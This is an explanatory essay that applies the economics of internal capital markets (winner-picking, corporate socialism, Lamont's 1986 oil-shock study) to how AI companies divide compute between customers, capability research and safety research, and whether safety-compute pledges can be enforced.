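# How AI companies allocate compute to safety research, and which pledges hold

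## How an AI company divides its compute

Companies that build advanced AI systems depend on compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips, which analysts measure in chip-hours, arithmetic operations or dollars. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, rent nearly all of theirs from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. They use it to answer customers' requests, to build stronger models, and to study how to keep those models from doing harm. Demand inside a company usually exceeds supply, so its leaders have to choose among these uses. In 2023 OpenAI promised one kind of safety work a fifth of the compute it had then secured, and others have since proposed minimum shares for every leading developer. These proposals raise the questions of whether safety research would lose out without such a promise and whether a company can bind itself to one.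 Economists have studied such questions about how firms divide resources internally for decades, mostly by looking at conglomerates.

### Three claims on the same chips

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), an economic model, divides a company's compute among three uses: serving customers, capability research and safety research. Serving customers means inference, or running a finished model to answer questions or write code, mostly for paying users. Capability research is work meant to make AI systems more powerful, including training new models. Safety research is work meant to make them less likely to cause harm, though companies draw its boundary differently. The three shares add up to one, so a larger share for safety research leaves less for the other two uses combined.

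Extra compute for safety therefore has to come from serving customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers lowers revenue now but keeps research on schedule. Taking it from capability research delays the next model, though customers notice nothing at first. In Gan's scenario, a company that halves its capability share from 50 to 25 percent of compute finishes its development programme in month 22 instead of month 18. The delay is only four months because Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, and that the company's stock of chips doubles every six months, so the slowed company does more of its work when chips are plentiful. Even a delay that short could help a rival.

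At that rate of growth, the stock of chips doubles in six months, so a safety team with a constant 5 percent share would get twice as many chips. Even if the company cut that share to 3 percent over the same six months, it could truthfully tell the team that they have more compute than ever.

### Estimates of the split

Outsiders can estimate roughly how much compute goes to research and how much to customers. Safety work sits somewhere inside the research figure.

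OpenAI's compute spending is clearest for 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts its research compute that year at around $5 billion. Only about $500 million of that paid for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for smaller experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work, and would include a safety team's experiments. Denain and Wu write for Epoch AI, an institute that tracks the inputs to AI development. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's total cloud bill for the year at $6.8 billion, so research took about three quarters of the bill and less than $2 billion was left for serving users.

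Anthropic's total for 2025 was also $6.8 billion, which Epoch AI divides into $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for inference, or 60 to 40. The research figure is what The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that Anthropic had spent on training. The inference figure comes from the same outlet's report of $4.5 billion in revenue and a 40 percent gross margin, which implies that serving customers cost the other 60 percent of revenue. This treats the entire cost of sales as chips, which probably overstates the share spent on inference slightly, and the revenue figure was a projection from December 2025. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates "somewhat speculative".

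Company accounts are only a rough guide to how an AI company divides its compute. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). About $19 billion of that went to research and development, according to a report on the same figures by the Chinese news agency 财联社, *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026). That is more than the $16.3 billion Epoch AI gives for all of OpenAI's cloud compute that year, so the research figure must include a good deal besides compute, such as researchers' pay.

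The same problem affects OpenAI's figures for the first quarter of 2026. *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026) relays $8.6 billion for research and development and $3.5 billion for the cost of revenue, most of it inference. Non-compute costs would have to make up at least $5.1 billion of the research and development figure for research compute to cost no more than inference. Share-based pay across the whole company was a little over $2.3 billion, so research probably still took the larger share of compute, though cash salaries and other costs in the figure leave some doubt.

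Gan concludes from Anthropic's own publications that paying customers accounted for at most 27 to 38 percent of the company's compute spending in 2026. The rest includes Anthropic's internal use of its models as well as research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives safety's share for one week, which Gan reports as about 6 percent of research compute.

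A pledge to spend a given share of compute on safety is worth more if the share is of all compute rather than research compute alone, but research is so large a part of the total that the difference is smaller than one might expect. On the 2025 figures, a fifth of all Anthropic's compute would have been $1.36 billion, compared with $820 million for a fifth of its research compute.

### Winner-picking

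An internal capital market is the process by which a company's headquarters divides money or other resources among its divisions. In *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources* (1997), the economist Jeremy Stein made the best-known argument that this process works well. He called its central activity winner-picking, which means moving resources to the divisions with the highest expected return. Brusco and Panunzi (2005) quote Stein's summary that "[h]eadquarters' job is to pick winners and losers in this competition."

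The argument starts with two projects that raise money separately. Each manager enjoys running a large project, so each tells the bank that their project's prospects are excellent. The bank cannot tell which manager is right, so it limits lending to both.

When the two projects share one headquarters, that headquarters knows more about them than the bank does. It also has control rights that a bank lacks, so it can move funds from one manager to the other without either's consent. Even a chief executive who cares only about the company's size has a reason to back the better project, because doing so makes the company larger. Outside investors know that the chief executive wants a larger company, so they may lend the combined company no more than they lent the two projects separately. Value still rises, because the same money is put to better use. The earlier working paper, Stein (1995), states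 explicitly that this can happen even when headquarters' own dealings with investors are "fraught with agency problems", meaning that investors have good reason to distrust it.

Suppose the strong project returns 3 on its first unit of funding and 2 more on its second, while the weak one returns 1.2 on its first. A bank that cannot tell them apart gives each a unit, for a total return of 4.2. A headquarters that can tell them apart gives both units to the strong project and gets 5.

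Stein's model also implies that headquarters may do this better when it oversees a small and focused set of projects. An AI company seems to fit that description, since it has few uses for its chips and its leaders understand the technology behind all of them. But safety projects are harder to compare with the other uses. Leaders can see revenue per chip daily and a new model's test scores within weeks, whereas a safety project's success may consist of preventing an accident.

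Winner-picking can weaken managers' incentives even when headquarters picks correctly. In *Reallocation of Corporate Resources and Managerial Incentives in Internal Capital Markets*, Brusco and Panunzi show that managers who value the funds under their control have less reason to work hard if they expect headquarters to take those funds away. A diversified company can then be worth less than its parts, even though every transfer was efficient when headquarters made it. Similarly, a safety team may never start a two-year study if it expects to lose its chips in month five. So even a company with no special commitment to safety could want a way to promise its safety team a stable allocation.

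### How chips differ from cash

Unlike money, chip time cannot be saved for later, and a company has usually paid for it whether or not anyone uses it. Some capacity always goes to waste this way. Denain and Wu note that research work tends to use chips less fully than final training runs do, because researchers wait between runs, debug and lose jobs to failures. A safety team with small jobs ready to run could use some of those hours with almost no effect on other teams. But if a company withholds chip-hours it pledged for the spring, it can make them up in the autumn only by taking chips that somebody else is using by then.

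The supply of compute is also close to fixed in the short run. Anthropic buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments made well before it uses the chips, and its spending commitments, most of them for infrastructure, exceed $895 billion, according to Rubio-Licht's *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (2026). It can get more compute quickly, but at a higher price. Of the $9.9 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, $5 billion went to short-term capacity that cost markedly more than the same compute under long contracts, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). Anthropic has plenty of cash, with $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Across the industry, demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity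 to supply them, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Stein's assumption of a fixed pot fits chips rather well, though it is only an approximation for a conglomerate that can issue bonds.

An AI company can also reallocate chips faster than a conglomerate can reallocate capital. A conglomerate that turns from oil to chemicals has to build plants, while an AI company can change which jobs its chips run, and its whole allocation can look different within weeks. This flexibility has limits. Epoch AI points out that a developer may lack operational control over the chips on which cloud partners run its models for their own customers, and so cannot turn those over to research. Anthropic warns investors that if its needs change, it may find itself holding leased infrastructure poorly suited to them. Neither limit stops a company from reassigning a safety team's chips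 if they are ordinary research chips.

Safety research's share of compute can change with customer demand, even if nobody's opinion of safety has changed. Anthropic told investors that its revenue depends mainly on usage and that long-term contracts do not cover much of it, while its obligations for chips run for years. When demand jumps, the company has a strong incentive to take chips from research immediately. When demand falls, it is still paying for chips that customers don't need, and research teams, including safety, may suddenly have plenty of compute.

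### What safety research earns the company

If the weak project in the invented example is safety research, its first unit of compute still earns the company 1.2. That unit is worth 4 to society as a whole, because it reduces the chance of an accident that would mostly harm people outside the company. The strong project, in this example, is worth the same to society as to the company. When headquarters moves the unit from safety research to the strong project, the company gains 0.8, but the total value to society falls from 7 to 5.

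There are three reasons to expect such a gap. A company can lose no more than it owns, however much damage it does to others. Its published safety findings help its rivals as much as they help the company. And a developer that slows down to be careful may fall behind one that does not, a situation economists study when they model AI development as a race.

How wide the gap is depends on what else safety research brings in. Take one chip-hour and write *C* for what it would earn the company in capability research. Let *H* be the total harm that the same hour would avert in safety research, and *a* the fraction of that harm which would have fallen on the company itself. Let *k* be the spillover, the extent to which safety research also makes models more capable, as a fraction of what capability research would have achieved. Add *T* for the trust of customers and *L* for whatever law and regulation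 make the work worth. A winner-picking headquarters gives the hour to safety when

*aH + kC + T + L > C*, or equivalently *aH + T + L > (1 − k)C*.

Society would count all of *H*. The company counts *aH*, and *a* may be tiny.

The inequality depends heavily on spillover. At *k* = 0, the benefits from trust, regulation and the company's own exposure to harm must justify safety research on their own. As *k* approaches 1, the right-hand side approaches zero and almost any benefit is enough. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably probably has a *k* close to 1, since customers will pay for the result. Research on whether a model would deceive its developers may have a *k* much nearer to 0. Headquarters can also choose among safety projects, and it would then favour those that double as product development. The total spent on safety could therefore be large even if little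 of it went to work that nobody else will fund.

Evidence on customer trust supports the same conclusion. In a survey of 820 decision-makers reported in Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase in the AI Platform*, 55 percent named reliability and controlling hallucinations (confident false statements) as their organisation's top challenge in adopting generative AI, and 53 percent pointed to privacy and security. The survey is a consultancy's, and it asked about challenges rather than purchases. Taken at face value, it means that buyers reward a model that makes fewer mistakes. They would have little reason to pay extra for research into losing control of AI, which would harm everyone, including non-customers.

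Regulation has so far raised *L* modestly. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that several US states require AI companies to publish descriptions of their safety practices, and argues that transparency alone is no longer sufficient. A company under such a law needs a safety practice to describe, but the disclosure requirement alone does not set how much compute that practice should get.

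AI companies think *C*, on the other side of the tradeoff, is very large. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing, the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves self-improving AI, and that it will slow down only if the whole industry does. If its leaders believe that, they will see taking an hour of compute from capability research as a large loss at almost any level of concern about safety.

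### Three rival predictions

If headquarters gives compute to the uses that bring the company the highest return, safety research loses compute whenever competing uses return more. Its share should shrink when customer demand surges or a rival's new model makes catching up urgent, and recover when a law or a scandal makes safety more valuable to the company. If safety research benefits the company's other work enough, its share need not shrink at all.

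Some economists expect close to the opposite, a pattern called corporate socialism, in which headquarters gives weak divisions more than their returns justify and strong divisions less. Scharfstein and Stein (2000) model this cross-subsidy in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, though Stein has also argued the opposing view, and they concede that it is far from obvious why the subsidy should be systematically inefficient. If AI companies behave this way, headquarters protects safety research because it is commercially weak, and its share of compute holds steady or grows while capability research booms.

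A third body of theory emphasizes office politics. It concerns influence costs, which are the losses caused when managers lobby for resources and when companies act to limit the lobbying. On this view, safety's share of compute depends on the bargaining power of the people who lead safety research, including whether the chief executive fears their resignation, whether they have allies on the board, and how well they argue. The share would change as people were promoted or left, even if nobody had changed their mind about what the research was worth.

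Before-and-after figures alone can't distinguish these explanations. A cut in safety compute could reflect winner-picking or the loss of a leader who championed the safety team. The order of events helps, but it can mislead, because a leader may resign after the team's compute is cut, and the resignation may then look like the cause. A steady share is also ambiguous, since it could reflect protection for a weak division or high spillover.

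None of the three theories includes the possibility that the people in charge care about safety for its own sake. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this legal form obliges it to "balance the pecuniary interests of our stockholders" against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. Leaders who took that duty seriously would fund more safety work than its private return justifies. Outsiders would find it very hard to distinguish this from corporate socialism.

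### A promise inside one company

All three theories assume that headquarters may change its mind, and the law normally allows this. A contract needs two parties who can each enforce it against the other, but a safety team is part of the company and has no separate legal existence, so it cannot own chips or sue for them. If headquarters promises the team a fifth of all compute in January and takes it back in June, the same legal person has made and withdrawn the promise. Headquarters can do this under the same authority that lets it pick winners.

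Individual researchers have contracts with the company and could in principle insist on a clause about compute. But employment contracts ordinarily deal with pay and duties, and a claim for damages would not restore the compute in time for the experiment. Announcing the promise publicly does less to make it enforceable than it might seem, because members of the public who gave nothing in exchange for it ordinarily have no contract to enforce. Investors may have a claim if a company misleads them about its plans, which gives companies a reason to word such announcements loosely.

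Anthropic gets some of its chips under a written contract with SpaceX. According to SpaceX's filing, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at the Colossus data centres, and either company may end the agreement on 90 days' notice. If SpaceX withheld the chips, Anthropic could take it to court. The Anthropic researchers who hope to use some of that capacity for safety have no comparable agreement, nor even a right to 90 days' notice. To give them one, a company would have to place the resources in a separate legal entity or come under a law that fixes the amount. Otherwise the promise has to be self-enforcing, which means that it lasts only while the company would lose more than it gained by breaking it.

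## Oil companies after the 1986 price fall

A division with no enforceable claim on its company's resources can lose its budget because another division has a bad year. The best-known evidence comes from the oil industry. Crude oil lost about half its value in the winter of 1985–86, so oil companies that also owned chemical plants or department stores had far less money coming in from oil. In *Cash Flow and Investment* (1997), the economist Owen Lamont examined whether those other businesses lost investment as a result.

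### Why the price fall is a useful test

When a division cuts its investment, outsiders can seldom tell whether the company ran short of money or the division ran short of good projects. In a recession both tend to happen at once. The 1986 price fall was close to a natural experiment, an event unplanned by researchers that changes one of these and leaves the other alone. Oil sold for about $28 a barrel in 1985 and for less than $15 during much of 1986, according to the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Saudi Arabia set off the fall by raising its output. The fall came largely as a surprise, and the managers of an oil company's department stores had done nothing to cause it.

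Oil companies cut spending within months. Exxon planned to spend about $8 billion in 1986, down from $10.8 billion the year before, and said it had reduced its plans for "all segments" of its operations (Los Angeles Times, *Exxon to Slash Spending; Oil Prices Blamed*, 1986). Chevron's vice-chairman said the price drop "cuts our income in half" (The Christian Science Monitor, *Falling oil prices squeeze the profit from US producing wells*). Across the industry, companies cut exploration and production budgets by a third, according to the National Petroleum Council (1987), which advises the US energy secretary. They had a clear reason to drill less, because oil from a new well would sell for half as much as before, but the price fall gave them no similar reason to spend less on non-oil businesses such as department stores.

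Lamont studied 26 companies that depended on oil income and 39 of their divisions in other industries. The companies included oil majors, such as Mobil and Chevron, and companies better known for other businesses, such as the chemical maker DuPont and the railway owner Union Pacific. One of the divisions was Montgomery Ward, Mobil's department store chain. Lamont checked the divisions by hand and dropped those that might share the fortunes of the oil business, for example because they sold to customers in an oil-producing region. He kept petrochemical divisions, which use oil as a raw material and so should have benefited from cheaper oil. The non-oil divisions' own cash flow generally rose.

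He then compared the divisions' investment with their industry medians. If every chemical company had cut investment in 1986, an equal cut at an oil company's chemical division would not have counted as an effect of the oil price.

The test combines two claims. The first is that a company with less cash or collateral invests less, even if its projects are as profitable as before. Collateral matters here because oil reserves, which a company can borrow against, had also lost value. The second is that a company's divisions share its financing problems. If either claim were false, a loss in oil should not have affected investment in the chemical plants, because the company would have borrowed to cover the gap or the chemical division would have raised its own money.

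### How far investment fell

Investment in the non-oil divisions fell by 1.46 percent of sales on average and by 0.95 percent in the median division. These are Lamont's figures, as reported in *Internal Capital Markets and Investment* (1997) by his main critic, the Federal Reserve economist Calvin Schnure. For a division with $1 billion in sales, the median cut is about $9.5 million. A few extreme cases make the average cut larger. Zapata, which had defaulted on some of its debt, cut investment in its non-oil division by 10.3 percent of sales, and without Zapata the average would be about 1.2 percent. Investment also fell significantly relative to the industry median, so a general slump in those industries cannot explain the result.

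The cuts fell mainly on divisions that the rest of the company had subsidised in 1985. Lamont pointed out that 5 of the 39 divisions had invested more that year than they earned before tax. He also found that, after allowing for the non-oil divisions' own cash flow, companies with more oil cash flow invested more in those divisions in 1985. His estimate of that relationship for 1986 was 0.00. Lamont concluded that companies "awash in cash" had subsidised weak businesses and then stopped.

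Schnure disputes both pieces of evidence. Among 877 companies in the same industries, 69 percent invested more than their pretax income in 1985, so 5 of 39 divisions, or 13 percent, is low and hardly a sign of excess. He also argues that if a shortage of oil money held back investment in 1986, the companies with the most oil money left should have invested the most, and an estimate of zero means that they did not. That objection seems strong, because the zero fits companies that had decided to stop subsidising better than companies that had run out of money.

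### Whether the companies were short of money

Schnure's main argument is that most of the 26 companies had money to spare. He assumes that a company invests either the amount it wants to, *W*, or its whole cash flow, *CF*, whichever is smaller:

*I* = min(*W*, *CF*).

If cash flow was more than enough to fund investment in 1985 but too small in 1986, investment started below cash flow and ended equal to it, so it must have fallen by less than cash flow did. Only 12 of the 26 companies fit this pattern. Cash flow rose at six others, including Mobil, where it went up by $520 million while investment fell by $329 million. Another seven cut investment by more than their cash flow fell, including Unocal, which lost $128 million of cash flow and cut investment by $665 million. The remaining company, Litton, increased its investment.

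There were other signs that the companies were financially comfortable. Fourteen of them bought back their own shares in 1986 and twelve issued bonds. The average increase in dividends was three times that of the year before. The group's holdings of cash and securities rose from $25.0 billion to $31.5 billion. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Shell and USX, a steel and oil group, account for about 94 percent of the increase, and half of the companies ended 1986 with less cash than they had a year earlier.

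Schnure concludes that the oil cash flow did not significantly affect investment in the other divisions. His figures support a narrower conclusion, that most of the companies could have afforded to keep investing. Their non-oil investment still fell relative to the industry, so something other than a lack of cash must explain much of the fall.

One possibility is that executives at headquarters had already lost faith in diversification. The Los Angeles Times' *Oil Firms Need to Recall How Quick Fixes Fail*, a column from March 1985, described oil companies pulling out of their side businesses. Arco had written off nearly $800 million of them, and Mobil had hired an investment banker to help it decide which to keep. The columnist doubted that Mobil would keep Montgomery Ward. A company that plans to sell a division may well cut investment in it whatever happens to the price of oil.

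Comparing divisions with an industry median does not solve this problem, because it corrects for changes that affect a whole industry but not for a change in one company's view of its own division. The petrochemical divisions are the best answer to the objection, since their prospects had probably improved, but even there headquarters may have had reasons that do not appear in any accounts. The 39 divisions are also not 39 independent tests, because all 26 companies went through the same event in the same year.

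### Evidence from other industries

Shin and Stulz (1998), in *Are Internal Capital Markets Efficient?*, looked for the same effect in the accounts of diversified companies in many industries. They found that a division's investment depends on the cash flow of the company's other divisions, but significantly less than on its own cash flow. Divisions with better prospects than the others were no less sensitive to the others' cash flow. If companies were picking winners, they should have protected investment in those divisions, though economists disagree about how well outsiders can measure a division's prospects.

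The link is stronger for small divisions, according to an earlier draft by Shin and Stulz, *An Analysis of Divisional Investment Policies* (1996). The draft covers about 3,000 companies from 1980 to 1992, and its estimates differ from those in the published article. Each number below is the change in a division's net investment associated with a one-unit change in the previous year's cash flow, both measured as a share of assets.

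| Division | Own cash flow | Other divisions' cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest, in companies with two or more divisions | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| Largest, in companies with two or more divisions | 0.047 | 0.019 |
| Smallest, in companies with five or more divisions | 0.021 (not significant) | 0.044 |
| Largest, in companies with five or more divisions | 0.065 | 0.001 (not significant) |

In a company with five or more divisions, if the cash flow of all but the smallest division falls by 10 percent of their assets, the smallest division's investment falls by about 0.44 percent of its own assets the following year. Net investment in the sample averaged roughly 3 percent of assets, so a typical small division would lose about a seventh of its net investment. In these companies, the small division's own results had no reliable effect on its investment.

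Shin and Stulz think the most likely explanation is what they call bureaucratic rigidity. Headquarters gives each division a customary share of the investment budget, and when cash is short it cuts every budget by the same proportion. If a division gets 5 percent of a $1 billion budget and headquarters cuts the total by a fifth, the division's budget falls from $50 million to $40 million, however well it has done. The largest division's budget is cut too, but that division generates much of the company's cash flow, so its investment appears to follow its own results.

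This explanation could reconcile Lamont's finding with Schnure's. A company with plenty of cash may still respond to bad news with a uniform cut. Exxon, which was not among the 26, reduced its plans for every segment. But uniform cuts would not explain why the subsidised divisions lost the most. Headquarters must have singled those out, either because money was tight or because it no longer believed in them.

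### A team that earns nothing

Shin and Stulz found that a division's investment follows its own cash flow most closely. A safety research team sells nothing, so it has no cash flow of its own, and its budget depends on how the rest of the company is doing and on what headquarters decides. The team might do its best work in a year when a price war wipes out the company's margins and still lose a third of its budget. An outsider who saw only the cut could easily conclude that the company thought the research was poor.

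The subsidised divisions in Lamont's study are the closest parallel to such a team, and they lost the most. But capability research doesn't bring in revenue either until a new model goes on sale, so a shortage of money threatens both kinds of research and is not in itself a reason to expect safety's share to shrink. That share would shrink only if executives saw capability research as an investment that will pay for itself and safety research as a subsidy the company can no longer afford.

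### When total compute is growing

Oil companies were cutting their total spending in 1986, whereas the leading AI companies are adding compute quickly. In a growing company, a bad year may mean only that the total grows less than planned. Even at Chevron, which did cut its total, the reduced budget was 30 percent below plan but only 12.5 percent below 1985 spending. The company had planned to raise its spending from $4 billion in 1985 to $5 billion but cut the new budget to $3.5 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chevron Moves to Pare 9,100 Jobs* (1986).

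Suppose an AI company has 100 units of compute, gives 5 to safety research, and expects to have 200 units next year. Revenue falls short, and it ends up with 160. If every team keeps its share, safety research gets 8 units, 20 percent less than the 10 it expected but 60 percent more than it had. So the bureaucratic rigidity that hurts a small division when budgets fall would help a safety team while compute is growing, provided its share is as slow to change as Shin and Stulz's account suggests.

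The oil companies' experience would apply to an AI company only if a fall in revenue also left it unable or unwilling to raise money elsewhere. In the draft, Shin and Stulz found no significant positive link between a small division's investment and other divisions' cash flow in companies that investors valued highly relative to their book assets. They did find a link in companies with low valuations, but the evidence was fairly weak. Presumably a highly valued company can sell shares or borrow to get through a bad year. The leading AI companies are highly valued now, so the danger to research budgets would be greater if their valuations fell while they still owed years of payments for chips.

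The shortage of money would then have to become a shortage of chips, which could take a while. An oil company that loses revenue can stop spending within weeks, but an AI company's long contracts may at first leave its researchers with chips to spare. The pattern Lamont found would probably appear only when contracts came up for renewal or the company began to sublet capacity, so a safety team might lose compute a year or more after revenue fell.

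## Conglomerates that overfund weak divisions

Some of the divisions that oil companies cut in 1986 had been subsidized, which is hard to explain if headquarters directs money to the divisions with the best prospects. Conglomerates have a reputation for overfunding their weakest divisions instead of putting them on what Scharfstein and Stein call "much-needed diets". In *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, they explain the subsidy as a form of pay. Managers of weak divisions are tempted to leave, and the chief executive finds it cheaper to keep them with bigger capital budgets than with bigger salaries.

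### Why managers of weak divisions need more persuading

The model covers two divisions over two periods. In the first period, each manager divides their time between running the division and rent-seeking, which strengthens the manager's own bargaining position but produces nothing for the company. By rent-seeking, Scharfstein and Stein mostly mean résumé-polishing, such as giving needless speeches and attending industry conventions that lead to job offers. They also consider managers who keep opaque accounts to make themselves hard to replace. In the second period, the chief executive invests new capital and has to persuade both managers to stay, because a replacement would produce less.

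Managers enjoy running productive divisions. Write *V* for a division's output, *b* for the manager's enjoyment per unit of output, *w* for cash pay and *O* for the value of the best outside offer. The manager stays if

*w + bV ≥ O*.

Suppose *b* is 2 percent, the strong division produces 500 and the weak one 100, and either manager could get an outside offer worth 3 by spending enough time on self-promotion. The strong division's manager already gets 10 from the job and would turn the offer down, so has no reason to seek it. The weak division's manager gets only 2, and the chief executive would have to add 1 to match the offer.

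The weak division's manager also loses less by rent-seeking. If rent-seeking takes enough time to cut a division's first-period output by a tenth, the strong division's manager gives up 1 and the weak division's manager gives up 0.2.

### Why the extra pay comes as capital

The chief executive could avoid distorting investment by paying the extra 1 in cash and leaving the capital where it earns the most, which investors would prefer. But the chief executive, not investors, hires division managers and sets their pay, and has personal reasons to save cash. In the simplest version of the model, the chief executive spends whatever is left of the operating budget on things they enjoy, such as travel. The argument also works if the chief executive wants to report high earnings before selling some shares.

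The capital budget is harder to divert. Investors can check that the company spent the money on physical capital, but Scharfstein and Stein assume that no court could enforce a particular split between divisions, perhaps because it is unclear which division owns a given piece of equipment. A chip cluster shared by several teams would pose the same problem.

Suppose the strong division earns 30 percent on its next unit of capital and the weak one earns 5 percent. Ten units would produce 13 in the strong division and 10.5 in the weak one, so moving them to the weak division loses 2.5. If the chief executive's own stake in output, *s*, is 5 percent, the move costs the chief executive 0.125. But the weak division's manager gets another 0.21 of enjoyment (2 percent of 10.5), so the chief executive can pay that manager 0.21 less in cash. The chief executive gains 0.085 overall, and investors bear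 nearly all of the 2.5 loss. The strong division's manager also loses a little, but enjoys the job enough to stay.

The chief executive keeps moving capital until the weak division's manager needs no more cash, the strong division's manager is ready to leave, or the returns become too unequal even for the chief executive. That last limit comes when

*(output of the next unit in the strong division) ÷ (output of the next unit in the weak division) = 1 + b/s*.

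With these numbers the limit is 1.4. The ratio in the example is 1.30 ÷ 1.05, or about 1.24, so the chief executive would keep shifting capital. A chief executive who bore the whole loss, with *s* equal to 1, would stop at a ratio of 1.02. Serious misallocation therefore happens only when the chief executive has a small stake in the results.

Overfunding also requires unequal divisions. When both are strong, neither manager engages in rent-seeking, such as polishing a résumé. When both are weak, both managers do, but shifting capital from one to the other would only create a new grievance, so the chief executive pays both in cash and invests efficiently. When both are middling, both managers may seek rents or neither may, because each may start just because the other is likely to.

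### Paying for cooperation

Rajan, Servaes and Zingales (2000), in *The Cost of Diversity*, explain similar transfers without assuming a self-interested chief executive. In their model, headquarters works for the owners but cannot promise in advance how the divisions will share profits. Each division can choose a project that is best for the whole company or a less valuable one whose profits it can keep. A 1998 summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, *The Diversification Discount and Inefficient Investment*, gives the example of Gucci. The handbag and perfume lines both benefit from the brand's reputation for quality, but either could damage that reputation to raise its own profits.

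In a simple example, the strong division would produce 10 by cooperating and the weak one 2, and they would split the total equally, for 6 each. The strong division instead chooses a defensive project that produces only 7, because it can keep all of it, and the company ends up with 9 instead of 12. If headquarters moved some capital to the weak division, cooperation would produce 8 and 3.5, and the strong division's share would be 5.75. A defensive project, still 70 percent as productive, would bring it only 5.6, so it would cooperate and the company would get 11.5. The owners would be better off than with 9, even though the capital earns less in the weak division.

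If the divisions have similar resources and prospects, Rajan and colleagues expect headquarters to send money to the better opportunities. The transfers to weak divisions appear as the divisions become more unequal. Maksimovic and Phillips (2006), in *Conglomerate Firms and Internal Capital Markets*, compare what the theories predict will happen to a division's investment as inequality within the company grows:

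| Division's prospects and resources, relative to the company average | Headquarters picks winners | Chief executive pays managers to stay | Headquarters pays for cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good prospects, large resources | Rises | Falls | Falls |
| Good prospects, small resources | Rises | Falls | Rises |
| Poor prospects, large resources | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Poor prospects, small resources | Falls | Rises | Rises |

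Rajan and colleagues tested their predictions on 13,947 company-years from 1980 to 1993, and the results matched the last column. Under either explanation for subsidies, a small division with poor prospects gains. Safety research resembles such a division if judged only by the revenue it brings in.

### Whether investment follows prospects

Most economists who test for corporate socialism measure a division's prospects with Tobin's Q, the market value of a company's shares and debt divided by the cost of replacing its assets. A high Q suggests that investors expect new investment in the business to pay well. Divisions have no share price, so researchers give each one the typical Q of independent companies in its industry. If a conglomerate allocates capital well, its divisions in high-Q industries should invest much more than those in low-Q industries, as independent companies do.

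*The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II* (Scharfstein, 1998) compared the divisions of 165 conglomerates in 1979 with independent companies. Divisions in high-Q manufacturing industries tended to invest less than the independents, and divisions in low-Q industries tended to invest more. The conglomerates' investment hardly responded to Q. The pattern was stronger among small divisions and in companies whose managers owned little of the stock. The link with ownership supports the model in which the chief executive's own incentives are the problem over Rajan and colleagues' theory, which does not predict that link.

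By 1994 only 53 of the 165 conglomerates were still independent and diversified. Another 55 had sold unrelated divisions, usually the smaller ones, to concentrate on one core business, and their investment had become more like that of independent companies. Buyers had acquired 55 of the remaining 57, and two had gone into liquidation.

In *Evidence on the Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, Ozbas and Scharfstein (2010) used a stricter comparison, matching divisions with independent companies of similar size, age and profitability in the same industry and year. The divisions' investment still responded less to Q, especially where top managers owned little stock. But the difference came from high-Q industries, where conglomerates invested too little. In *Efficiency of the internal capital markets and corporate spinoff decision*, Ahn also found that companies allocated funds inefficiently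 before spinning off a division, but found little evidence that low-Q divisions invested too much or were subsidized by other divisions.

So the evidence that strong divisions lose funding is firmer than the evidence that weak ones gain it. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, investors who expect misallocation give the company less to invest in total, so weak divisions may not receive all the funding that strong ones lose.

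Matvos and Seru (2014), in *Resource Allocation within Firms and Financial Market Dislocation*, estimated that the weaker division gets capital as if it were 12 percent more productive than it is, and the stronger one as if it were 9 percent less productive. This bias would erase the gap in the earlier example, because a unit of capital that produces 1.05 in the weak division and one that produces 1.30 in the strong division would both count as about 1.18.

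Evidence from outside ordinary conglomerates also fits. Larrain, Sertsios and Urzúa studied business groups made up of two companies in unrelated industries between 2009 and 2013. When a group split up, the companies left on their own cut investment. They used shocks to the other company's industry to separate cause from effect. Companies that had performed poorly before the split were among the most affected, as one would expect if a stronger partner had been supporting them.

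Companies can also spread investment too evenly for reasons unrelated to restless managers. Brusco and Panunzi show that a company may do well to promise each division at least part of the funds it generates, to protect managers' incentives. In *A Q Theory of Internal Capital Markets*, by Dai, Giroud and colleagues, divisions' risk matters as well as their productivity, so a safe but less productive division could get more capital than its productivity alone would justify.

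### Disputes over the evidence

Tests that estimate a division's Q from independent companies depend on matching the division to companies in the same industry. Belén Villalonga (2004) checked the industry codes in Compustat, the standard database of company accounts, against US census records. In more than 80 percent of cases, the code assigned to a division did not match its largest industry.

Errors of this kind make investment look less responsive to Q than it is. Suppose a division raises its investment by 0.10 for each extra point of Q, but half the variation in measured Q is random error. A researcher would estimate a response of 0.05 and might conclude that headquarters was neglecting good opportunities. Toni Whited (2001) corrected for measurement error and found no significant difference between conglomerate divisions and independent companies, according to Maksimovic and Phillips'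 2006 survey. Her correction depends on a particular statistical model, and failing to find a significant difference doesn't prove there is none. Her result still removes much of the support the earlier estimates gave to corporate socialism.

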